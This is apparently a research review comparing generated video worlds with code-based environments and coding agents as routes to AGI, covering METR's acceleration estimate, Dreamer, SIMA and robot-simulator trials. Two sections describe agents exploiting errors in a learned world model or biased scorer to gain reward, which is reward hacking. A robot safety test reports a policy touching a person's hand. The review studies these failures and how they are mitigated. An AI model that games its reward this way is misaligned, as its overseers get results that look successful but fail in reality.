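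Code suits this method because the environment is itself software. A developer can copy a project a thousand times, run an agent on every copy, and restore each one exactly afterwards, which is impossible with a physical environment such as a kitchen. Running the program also shows what it actually does, so there is no sim-to-real gap. Rodney Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model applies almost literally here.

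Coding agents also start with an advantage in their training data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the limits of automated research, points out that training text contains the code programmers write, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. A nurse who calms a frightened patient, for example, leaves at most a line in the notes.

According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, the test built from real software faults. A repair can pass every test and still be badly written or break a project's conventions. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents do so poorly at serving code, which has to be fast and reliable as well as correct, though OpenAI's figures don't establish the cause.

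OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published full accounts of how they trained their best models. They are publicly known to use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and to buy some of the practice environments from specialist companies. Reed cites one supplier, Mechanize, which says each environment takes an engineer about a week to build and targets a single weakness noticed in a leading model. These environments are hand-made software. The labs may also use language models to simulate computers, as Alibaba's Qwen team does, but outsiders can't tell how much this contributes.

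No laboratory has publicly credited its progress in coding to generated video, and OpenAI closed its video product, Sora, to concentrate on text-based models. This is good evidence that AI can improve at coding without generated worlds like Genie's, but weaker evidence that text alone is enough, since the leading models also train on images.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Agents can finish many research tasks without making research much faster, for instance if people spend the time they save on checking the agents' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up research overall. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

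METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR compared the growth of a combined benchmark score since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

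*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

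Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

In the critical-path example, a delay to coding and AI research matters more than a delay to robots once automated research more than doubles the speed of robot work. A 1.8-fold speed-up would fall just short. But the example concerns research that no longer needs people, and Anthropic's research still needs them, so the eventual speed-up could be much larger. It could also be smaller, because METR measured progress on computer tasks with clear answers, and progress on robots may depend on other things.

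### Coding agents that build world models

*AutoWorldModel-Bench* directly tested whether AI could supply better world models by asking coding agents to improve a basic world model of a game. The agents succeeded in 63 of 64 sessions. In 91% of the sessions, the most successful change was substantial, such as a new training objective, a different way of representing the state or a new architecture. Nobody had told the agents which of these to try, so their work was closer to research than following a specification would be.

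Building something like Genie would be harder, because the benchmark's world models never have to interpret pictures and each experiment takes only minutes. At five minutes a run, an agent can try 288 ideas in a day. If a run took a week on a large cluster, as training a video model might, the agent would have to choose its ideas much more carefully. The count of 63 also shows only how often the agents made an improvement, not how large it was.

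Agents can also write the rules of a world as a program. People and other programs can inspect, test and correct rules written in code, which is hard with a neural network. *Agent2World* (2025) tested this approach on 18 environments, most of them involving simulated physics. All the methods worked better when the states were discrete, like squares on a board, than when they varied continuously, like the angle of a joint. This is a limitation for robots, because continuous motion matters most for them. Language models that wrote the program in one go did worse than those that followed a refinement procedure designed by experts. The models were older than today's, and newer ones may need less help.

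*Code World Model* (2026), a separate project from Meta's language model of the same name, combines code with video. A coding agent keeps the state of the world in a program and updates it, and a video model turns that state into realistic pictures. In principle this solves the problem of the locked door, since the program would record that the door is locked, however long the player is away. It also means that good coding agents help produce better generated worlds, as OpenAI's side of the argument would predict. The video model still has to learn from footage what things look like and draw what the program specifies.

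### When experiments are slow

Training an agent to do research takes many attempts, and each attempt may involve training another model. A language model can write thousands of proposed experiments with fairly little compute, because the computers process them in batches, but each experiment then needs its own machine and has to run to the end. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* treats the machine time these experiments need, rather than the learning algorithms, as the main obstacle.

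Training also continues to change the agent while a slow experiment runs, so the result applies to an earlier version of the agent. Training programs correct for this by weighting each result by how much more or less likely the current agent is to take the same action than the earlier version was. If every update makes the action 10% more likely, the weight after 20 updates is 1.1^20, or about 6.7. A few old results can then dominate the training. Programs usually limit the weights to prevent this, but doing so discards much of what the agent could have learned.

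Yang and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Illinois, tried replacing most of the experiments with predictions. They gave an ordinary language model the task and the agent's proposed solution, and asked it to predict the result. This is a world model in the textbook sense, with a proposed solution as the action and a test result as the next state. Its predicted score, r̂, is

r̂ = r + b + ξ,

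where r is the true score, b is a systematic error, or bias, and ξ is random noise.

Noise in the world model's scores slows learning but averages out over many attempts. A bias that is the same for every solution does no harm, because the training program subtracts the group average. Bias does harm when it varies between solutions. Suppose the world model overrates complicated solutions by 0.2. A complicated solution with a true score of 0.6 then gets 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 given to a simple solution that works better. The agent will learn to write complicated solutions that work less well, and more training will strengthen the habit. Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained agent and the best possible one includes a term that grows with the square of the largest bias and that no amount of training can remove.

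As a remedy, they run real experiments for about 10% of the groups of attempts, use the results to learn how predicted scores relate to true ones, and adjust the remaining predictions. The adjustment always preserves the order of the scores, so it can correct a world model that predicts scores that are too high overall, but it can't move the simple solution above the complicated one. The real experiments provide some protection against that, because the method measures how far the adjusted predictions are from the true scores and relies more on the real results when the predictions get worse.

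Training was three to four times as fast as with real experiments alone, and the resulting agents were at least as good. The agents, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, beat models with 48 billion and 120 billion parameters on benchmarks the agents hadn't trained on. The approach also worked for training robot policies.

This result partly supports both sides. A learned simulator made training AI research agents much faster, so world models may well help with AGI for computer work. But the team could also train its agents without the simulator, only more slowly, and the simulator was a language model that predicted scores, which is nothing like Genie. Faster training also doesn't make research itself three to four times as fast, because a trained agent still has to run real experiments to discover anything the simulator can't predict.

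### Where success is hard to measure

Reed objects that automated research will improve AI mainly at things it can measure from inside a data centre. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that most valuable work has no record to practise on. AI researchers might invent ways to learn from far less data, but that doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Coding is an exception, so success there is a poor guide to other work.

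Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation could replace the missing practice. First, the automated researchers would need to know what success looks like to build the simulation, and they couldn't check this without access to the real task. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can calculate how customers will respond to a new product, because the customers themselves don't know yet.

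The first answer seems too strong. The Qwen team's agent learned to search the real web by practising on an invented one, and it learned more than an agent that practised on a live search engine. But the team used real searches to check whether the training had worked, which is Reed's point. The second answer applies less to robots than to businesses. A cup has no preferences, and its weight and grip are the same whether or not anyone has measured them, though someone still has to measure them.

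Another reply is that AI researchers could invent a system that learns on the job, as people do, and so needs little practice beforehand. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on. The recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, where models had to work out each game as they played, are some evidence against this, although outsiders don't know what the models had practised on.

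Reed argues against the idea that automated research alone will quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, but accepts that AI can reach that level by working in the wider economy and learning from the results. More than a billion people already use AI, so some of that learning may be under way.

METR's latest tests give Reed some support. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' job, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

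Choosing a new research direction is also hard to teach by reinforcement learning because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. A laboratory may need months to find out whether it chose well, and it seldom learns how the ideas it rejected would have worked out.

Poor judgement about which ideas to test may not matter much when experiments are quick and inexpensive. Suppose that 5 out of 100 ideas work. If each takes an hour to test, an automated laboratory can test them all in 100 hours on one machine, or in one hour on 100 machines. But if each takes a month on a cluster that costs millions of dollars, someone has to choose which ones to test. Most research on large models and robots is expensive in this way. A world model that predicted the results of experiments could also help here by making up for some of the judgement that today's models lack, provided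 that it was right about new ideas as well as familiar ones.

### The data that research cannot supply

Automated researchers could get more out of existing recordings, for example by inferring actions from unlabelled video, as Genie does. They could also write better physics simulators and decide which data robots should collect next. But better algorithms don't provide new recordings of physical events, such as a robot dropping a plate. Robots collect that data in real time, and somebody has to build, maintain and repair the robots.

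The effect on the critical path depends on how much of the remaining work is like this. Let p be the share of the robot work that research can't speed up, and suppose that the rest goes s times as fast. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s).

| Share that research cannot speed up | Rest goes 4 times as fast | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast |
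|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| A quarter | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Half | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Three-quarters | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If half of the work is collecting data and testing real machines, automated researchers can at most double the overall speed, however good they are. A delay to the robots would then always set the work back at least as much as a delay to coding. Concentrating on coding first is the faster route to AGI that can do all work only if that share is well below half, or if something can reduce it. Nobody has measured the share. A simulator that could replace most of the real trials would reduce it, whether a person wrote the simulator or a model like Genie generated it.

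## Experiments with agents trained inside generated worlds

A simulator can replace real trials only if what an agent learns in it still works outside it. Google DeepMind's main argument for Genie, that it offers agents an "unlimited curriculum" (Parker-Holder and Fruchter), depends on this. Agents learn from practice in generated worlds, but there is little evidence so far that this practice makes them better at unrelated tasks or teaches them more than ordinary games would.

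A curriculum needs worlds, suitable tasks and a way to tell when the agent has succeeded. Google said in 2025 that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates the results of the agent's actions, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Something else has to choose the tasks and give the rewards.

### Training in imagination

Most experiments with learned worlds have used a copy of one existing game. Researchers call the method training in imagination, and it has four steps:

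1. Record people or programs playing the game, including the pictures, the actions and any rewards.
2. Train a world model on the recordings to predict the next picture and reward.
3. Let the agent's policy practise in rollouts. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy picks again. If more reward follows than expected, training makes that action more likely.
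4. Test the policy in the real game.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper made this approach popular. In one experiment, the player dodges fireballs in a simple version of Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves, trained a world model on them, and then trained a policy entirely inside the model. In the real game, their best policy survived for about 1,090 time steps on average, compared with about 210 for random moves.

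### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a much longer task. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world, gathers wood, makes better and better tools, and then digs for the diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. All the DreamerV3 agents trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at normal speed. Several strong competing algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, but none found a diamond. DreamerV3 practised inside its world model but kept collecting new experience from the real game.

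Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid Minecraft players. Dreamer 4 had no access to the real game until its final test, when they ran it in 1,000 new hour-long games and compared it with agents that had only learned to copy human players.

| Agent | How it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT | Copied players in 270,000 hours of YouTube video, with inferred actions | Made sticks in 53% of games |
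| Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images | Copied the paid players | Made an iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | Learned from the paid players, then practised in imagination | Made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7% |

The iron pickaxe is a better measure of the difference between the agents than the diamonds, which attracted the most attention but were obtained in only seven games (0.7%).

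Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 before it had practised in imagination, when it could only copy the players. It still did better than Gemma 3, so learning to predict the game's video had taught it something useful for playing. Practice made it succeed more often and faster, with larger gains on items that are harder to get. This is good evidence for the method, because practice was the main difference between the two versions.

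The world model was accurate enough for people to play in. A person using only its predictions completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the larger version of Oasis, the earlier imitation of Minecraft, the player completed five of them. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player hadn't built.

When Hafner and colleagues supplied the player's actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings, the model got 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of picture accuracy, and 100% by another. This makes it more plausible that a future model could learn from ordinary web video, which has no record of actions.

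But Dreamer 4 practised in a copy of one game and was tested in that same game, so it shows that an agent can learn in a generated world but gives little evidence about the value of unlimited worlds. Genie offers far more variety, but Hafner and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, wrote that models like Genie 3 still have trouble simulating the exact physics of handling objects, which limits their use for training. Hafner's team couldn't include Genie 3 in their comparison because the model allowed only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

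### When an agent exploits its world model

Ha and Schmidhuber also found that this kind of training can teach an agent tricks that fail in the real game. One of their agents learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs fade as they formed. It survived about 2,090 steps in the world model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random.

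This happens because training searches for whatever earns reward, and some of the model's mistakes increase the agent's reward. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 useless plans, and the world model has a 1% chance of wrongly rating each one as excellent. About ten will look excellent, and the agent will learn one of those, even though the model is right 99% of the time.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, so that a trick that worked in one rollout would often fail in the next. The agent's score in the model fell to about 920, but its score in the real game rose to about 1,090. DreamerV3 has a more direct safeguard. If the agent tries a trick in the real game that works only in the world model, the trick fails and the world model learns from the failure.

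Dreamer 4 couldn't check its ideas in the game, so Hafner and colleagues made it costly to behave very differently from the recorded players. They kept a frozen copy of the policy from before practice, π₀, and subtracted a penalty from the training objective:

0.3 × Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the current policy takes action a, and the sum covers all the actions. If the old policy took an action half the time and the new one always takes it, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.2. If the old policy took it only once in 1,000 times, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 1,000, or about 2.1. The agent can still learn unusual behaviour, but only if the model keeps predicting that it will pay off. The disadvantage is that this also discourages good ideas that the recorded players never had.

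The team also tried not to make the world model too optimistic. They trained the policy on the parts of the recordings where players succeeded, but trained the model's predictions on ordinary play. They also hid the current task from the part of the system that predicts the next picture, so that it couldn't generate a success just because the agent was trying for one. Genie 4 may generate such false successes when Gemini steers the scene.

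### SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3

Google DeepMind has tried its own version of the unlimited curriculum with SIMA 2, an agent that sees a game's screen and controls it with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, training it mostly on recordings of people playing. All its original training took place in seven commercial games and three research environments, none of them made by Genie.

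The team then put SIMA 2 into realistic-looking cities and landscapes generated by Genie 3. The agent could find its way to places and objects there, although it had practised only in games. This shows that skills learned in ordinary games can carry over to generated worlds, but not that generated worlds can teach new skills, because the agent was only tested in them.

A smaller experiment did train the agent, SIMA 2, in Genie 3. One Gemini model set tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. It practised in urban worlds, and the team also tested it in natural ones, with tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

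The SIMA Team call this the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. It is the most direct evidence for Google DeepMind's argument, and the improvement in unfamiliar scenery is encouraging. But the tasks mostly involved navigating to something, and Genie 3 generated both the practice and test worlds. The agent may have learned about streets and forests, or just how Genie 3 responds to key presses. Testing it afterwards in an ordinary game would help show which.

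The same training method also worked without Genie. In ASKA, a commercial Viking survival game that was new to SIMA 2, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After practising on tasks that Gemini scored, it passed the success threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people with several hours' experience. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and using menus, a wider range of actions than in the Genie experiment. Gemini's tasks and scores seem to matter at least as much as whether the world is generated.

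Hadsell and colleagues list advanced physics and natural human motion among Genie 4's improvements, and both could make its worlds better for training agents. A team could check this by training two identical agents, one in Genie 3's worlds and one in Genie 4's, and then testing both in a world that neither model generated.

Google DeepMind wants SIMA to lead to agents that can run inside robots, according to Frederic Besse, an engineer on the project (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The games researcher Julian Togelius is open-minded about this but notes that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games" (NYU Tandon, *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*).

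### Does better-looking video help?

Genie's pictures have improved faster than anything else about it, so it matters whether better pictures make better agents. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a range of video generators, using them for planning, not for training. An agent proposed several courses of action, the generator predicted a video of each, and the agent carried out the one with the best predicted result. It then looked at the new scene and planned again.

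| Task | Success without a video model | Success with the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the spot where a photograph was taken | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Moving objects with a simulated robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The video models helped the agent look around and find its way, but hardly helped it handle objects. The robot-arm test had 200 attempts, so a gain of two percentage points is only four more successes. Zhang and colleagues think the models are much better at predicting how a view changes than at predicting contact between objects. A weaker controller for the arm improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that only brought it level with the better controller working alone.

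Success depended more on whether the predicted view matched the one that the agent's action actually produced than on how attractive the video was. A generator with 1.5 billion parameters, given extra training on actions and their results, reached 61.0% on the recognition task. A generator about nine times as large, which made attractive clips but had no such training, reached 58.3%. However, the best score on that task, 64.8%, came from Runway's commercial Gen-4 model without any extra training.

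The results suggest that a developer who wants better agents should make the world respond correctly to actions before making it look better, although these generators are older than Genie 4 and a training world doesn't have to match any particular real place.

### Transfer from games to other tasks

Generated worlds can help with AGI for computer work only if practice in them improves skills such as mathematics and programming. SIMA 2's results suggest that it does not. The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with the same Gemini model without the game training and found that it scored 8% lower on programming, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions, losses the team describes as modest. The training did greatly improve performance on the game tasks, from a 3% success rate to close to human level.

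Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, got a more hopeful result with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. They trained it by reinforcement learning on two simple games, Snake and Rotation. In Snake, the player steers a snake towards apples on a grid. In Rotation, the player sees an object before and after a turn and works out the angle. They then tested the model on mathematics questions with pictures, which it had not seen in training.

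| Training | Mathematics | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Snake, without hints on how to reason | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| Snake, with hints | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| Snake and Rotation, with hints | 50.6% | 57.1% |

Training on both games raised the mathematics score by about three points and the geometry score by twelve. A similar model trained directly on mathematics problems scored 50.1% in mathematics, slightly less than the model that had played the games. The version with random answers improved very little, so the model had to learn to play well to get most of the benefit.

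Without the hints, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. Another AI model had written the hints, which included advice such as working out distances on the grid to find the nearest apple. Much of the gain in mathematics therefore seems to have come from practising mathematical reasoning while playing Snake. The gain in geometry was more robust.

The games were ordinary software, with fixed rules that moved the snake and determined which answers were right. An AI model generated the objects for Rotation, but a conventional program turned them, so the true angle was always known. Pictures weren't essential either. When Xie and colleagues described the Snake board only in words, the model's average score across mathematics, geometry and puzzles about blocks rose from 49.1% to 59.6%, compared with 62.3% when it was also given images of the board.

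The training method mattered more than the pictures did. When Xie and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate correct answers on the same Snake data, its mathematics score fell to 38.0%. SIMA 2 also learned largely by imitation, which may partly explain why its other skills got worse. An agent that learned in Genie's worlds mainly by trial and error might keep more of its other skills.

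*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports transfer between two coded games, Minesweeper and FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes. An agent trained on one game could learn to play the other without any change to its underlying model. Because the rules were different, its designers conclude that the agent carried over a general way of reasoning and planning. These are small experiments on models that are now old, and today's leading models may have less to gain from Snake. But they do show that practice in a game, even a very simple one, can help elsewhere, which the unlimited-curriculum argument depends on.

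### Generated worlds compared with worlds written in code

Someone choosing between the two kinds of training world has to consider their cost, their variety and how reliably they can reward the agent.

| | Written in code | Generated as video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new world | Up to weeks of work, though coding agents can do more of it | A sentence or a picture |
| Cost of each hour of practice | Very low for simple games | High, because a large model draws every frame |
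| Variety | Limited by what someone has programmed | Almost unlimited scenery, but few kinds of action |
| Reward | A program can check the result exactly if it has access to the state | Another model has to judge the video |

Coded worlds are cheaper when agents practise for a long time in a few worlds, and generated worlds are cheaper when they practise briefly in many. In a hypothetical example, a coded world costs $5,000 to write and one cent an hour to run, while a generated one costs nothing to write and $2 an hour to run. The coded world becomes cheaper overall after about 2,500 hours, or 150,000 one-minute attempts. If a coding agent could write the world for $50, the coded world would be cheaper after about 25 hours.

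Genie's main advantage is variety. A laboratory could produce a thousand different kitchens in an afternoon, far faster than human designers could. Coded games have fewer settings but often give the agent far more to do, including crafting, building, trading and fighting.

Reward may be the hardest problem for generated worlds. Genie has no list of objects that a program could check, so the SIMA Team used Gemini to judge success from video. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the agent succeeds at a new task 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge will correctly pass 45 and wrongly pass 95. About two-thirds of the rewarded attempts will be failures, and the problem is worst when the agent starts learning.

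Code doesn't always solve this, because commercial games usually don't expose their internal state. The SIMA Team often had to use on-screen messages to test its agent, and for some tasks it needed five people to judge each video. Mixed systems could combine the advantages of generation and code, as Rotation did on a small scale by using generated objects with a coded check.

### An experiment that would settle the question

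The unlimited-curriculum argument is testable. A laboratory could start with four copies of the same model and give each the same amount of computing:

- one practises in generated worlds;
- one practises in worlds written in code;
- one trains on more text, programming and mathematics; and
- one practises in a mixture of generated and coded worlds.

The computing budget should include drawing the worlds and judging the attempts, because these steps take a lot of computing in generated worlds. If 100 attempts in a coded world take as much computing as one in a generated world, the agent has to learn 100 times as much from the generated attempt for the two methods to be equally efficient. The laboratory should also repeat the comparison with equal numbers of attempts to show whether agents learn more per attempt in generated worlds. That would matter if generated worlds later needed less computing.

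The laboratory would then test all four models on the same tasks, none of which had been used in training. If the goal is AGI for computer work, these could include repairing software, planning machine-learning experiments and learning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. If the goal is AGI for all work, they would have to include handling physical objects in the real world. If two models each succeed about half the time, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points takes roughly 4,400 attempts by each. The laboratory would also need to repeat the training several times to rule out a lucky run.

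If the model trained in generated worlds did best on software and research tasks, OpenAI's decision to focus on text would look like a mistake. If it did best only on tasks with physical objects, Genie would matter for robots and much less for automating research. If the model trained in coded worlds did as well on everything, a lab could get the benefits of an unlimited curriculum by having coding agents write it.

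## Trials with robots and self-driving cars

In several trials, world models have helped real robots follow new instructions or helped engineers predict which policy would work best. The models are weakest when a robot touches something. Researchers adapted them with recordings of robots, so they are not general-purpose models like Genie. Google DeepMind launched Genie 4 without any trial showing that practice in its worlds makes a robot better at a physical task.

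### Why robots are short of data

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but robot data almost always has to be collected on purpose. A robot's policy needs recordings that match what its cameras saw with the movements it made. These recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, and the policy learns to copy these demonstrations. Many leading policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

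*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used DROID, a large open collection of 95,599 recordings from 564 scenes. Most last less than half a minute, so the collection amounts to a few hundred hours. By comparison, Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). An operator who recorded 2,000 hours of demonstrations a year would need 500 years to produce a million hours.

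Internet video can't simply replace demonstrations, because it shows a hand closing around a cup but not the commands or forces involved. Recordings of one robot may also be of little use for training another. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes moving skills between robot bodies as incredibly difficult. Even Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a robot from its feet to its fingertips, needed specific training for every task in its launch video. Google used a mix of teleoperation, video examples and simulation, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

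### The sim-to-real gap

Physics simulators can give robots practice much faster than people can. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia ran thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor. Within about 20 minutes they had trained a policy that let the simulated robot walk over uneven ground, and it also worked on the real robot. Walking suits this method because engineers know the size and weight of the robot's legs, and the forces on a foot on hard ground are fairly easy to compute.

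Handling objects is harder, because a robot in a kitchen meets things that nobody has measured. Suppose two fingers hold a cup of mass m, each pressing with a force N. The cup stays put only if

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the friction coefficient, which is higher for surfaces that grip each other well, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram cup needs about 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5, but more than 7 if the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2. A policy that practised only on simulated dry cups may drop the wet one. This is one example of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulation to a real machine.

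Engineers often try to close the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying the simulated friction, weight and lighting, so that the policy learns to cope with a wide range of conditions. OpenAI did this in 2019 with a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. After the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand solved 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest.

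The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind lists other drawbacks of physics simulators in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Somebody has to find or make a digital version of every object. Soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and making the images match a real camera's can take months of expert work.

A learned video model avoids much of this labour, since it can start from a photograph and generate cloth as easily as wood. But video doesn't record touch. Fingers pressing a cup with 3 newtons of force look almost the same as fingers pressing with 7, until the cup slips. A video model may therefore narrow the visual part of the sim-to-real gap while widening the physical part.

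### Practising on imagined attempts

World models can make training data. Guo and colleagues, at Stanford and Tsinghua universities, wanted to improve a robot arm's policy without recording more demonstrations. They took a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on the DROID dataset to predict what the arm's cameras would show after each movement. Training took two to three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

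They made three changes so that a policy could act inside the video:

- The model predicts three camera views together. One is from the robot's wrist, where the contact between gripper and object is easiest to see.
- Each predicted frame depends on the arm's position at that moment, so movements that differ by a few centimetres have visibly different results.
- The model also receives seven earlier frames, spaced a second or two apart, and uses the arm's position to find the relevant ones.

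Models with only one camera view made mistakes such as showing an object jump into the gripper before the gripper had reached it. DROID also helped because it includes about 19,000 failed attempts, and a world model trained only on successes has little chance to learn what failure looks like.

In rollouts, the policy chose about a second of movement at a time, and the scenes stayed consistent for more than 20 seconds.

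The team used Ctrl-World to improve π0.5, a vision-language-action policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on unfamiliar objects and instructions. They generated 400 attempts at each task, varying the wording of the instructions or the starting positions. People picked out the 25 to 50 successful attempts, and the team trained π0.5 to copy them. Its average success rate on the real robot rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

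That is a large gain, but most of it probably came from the policy interpreting instructions better. In one example, the team changed "place glove in box" to "pick up the cloth and put it inside the box". If the policy succeeds with the second wording, it can already make the right movements, and the new training only has to connect those movements with the first wording. Guo and colleagues expect that Ctrl-World is not yet accurate enough to improve success on instructions the policy already interprets correctly, where failures more often come from the movements. Its predictions of collisions, sliding and rotation were imprecise.

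The experiment also doesn't show whether imagined attempts are better than the alternatives. The team compared the trained policy only with the same policy before training, not with one that had received new human demonstrations or practised in a physics simulator. If each imagined attempt lasts 20 seconds, watching 400 at normal speed takes more than two hours. An operator who needs two minutes for each demonstration, including tidying up, could record about 65 in that time, which is more than the number of imagined attempts the team kept. Imagined attempts would have a clearer advantage if another model could judge them reliably, because they would then need neither a robot nor a person.

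### Testing policies before using them

Testing also takes a lot of robot time. Comparing eight policies on 80 variations of a set of tasks requires 640 trials, or 32 hours at three minutes each. A laboratory may want to repeat the trials whenever the policies change.

In the Veo study, the Gemini Robotics Team tried to predict the results instead. They trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, on recordings of robots. Given the opening images from four cameras and a sequence of arm positions, the adapted model generates the video that should follow. A policy can then act in the video much as π0.5 acted in Ctrl-World.

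The team tested eight versions of a Gemini policy on five table-top tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The 80 variations included misspelled instructions and instructions in other languages. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The team then compared the predictions from the videos with real trials, running more than 1,600 across the study.

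The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its scores rose roughly in line with the real ones, but it underestimated their success rates. A laboratory could use such a simulator to choose the best of several policies, but not to tell a customer how often the robot will succeed.

The team measured ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they found the others that the simulator had wrongly ranked above or below it, and took the largest gap in real success rates. They then averaged these gaps over all the policies. A perfect ranking scores zero, and if the simulator reverses two policies that really succeed 70% and 60% of the time, the score is 0.10.

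The team also tested the simulator on scenes unlike those in its training data. They used an image generator to change the background, add soft toys as distractions, or replace the object the robot had to move, and then built the same scenes for real. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would cause the least trouble and a new object the most. The ranking error was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. With so few conditions, a high correlation is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger test. The simulator was also worse at distinguishing policies when the object was new, because all of them did badly.

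The videos sometimes showed why a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. In one safety test, the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led the robot to touch a person's hand beside the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team reproduced both errors on a real robot with props. This seems to be one of the best uses for generated video, because it can reveal errors like touching a hand without putting a person at risk.

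The simulator had trouble with contact too. It struggled with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Such errors would have more time to accumulate in longer tasks, and many household jobs take far longer than eight seconds.

Even so, this study is some of the best evidence that generated video could speed up the development of capable robots. If a laboratory tested all eight policies in simulation and only the best two on the robot, it would need 160 real trials instead of 640. That would reduce the share of robot work that automated research can't speed up. Physics simulators can also screen policies, with the advantage that programmers can build in the rules of contact. The team didn't run one alongside Veo, so the study doesn't show which would predict real results better.

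### Planning a robot's movements

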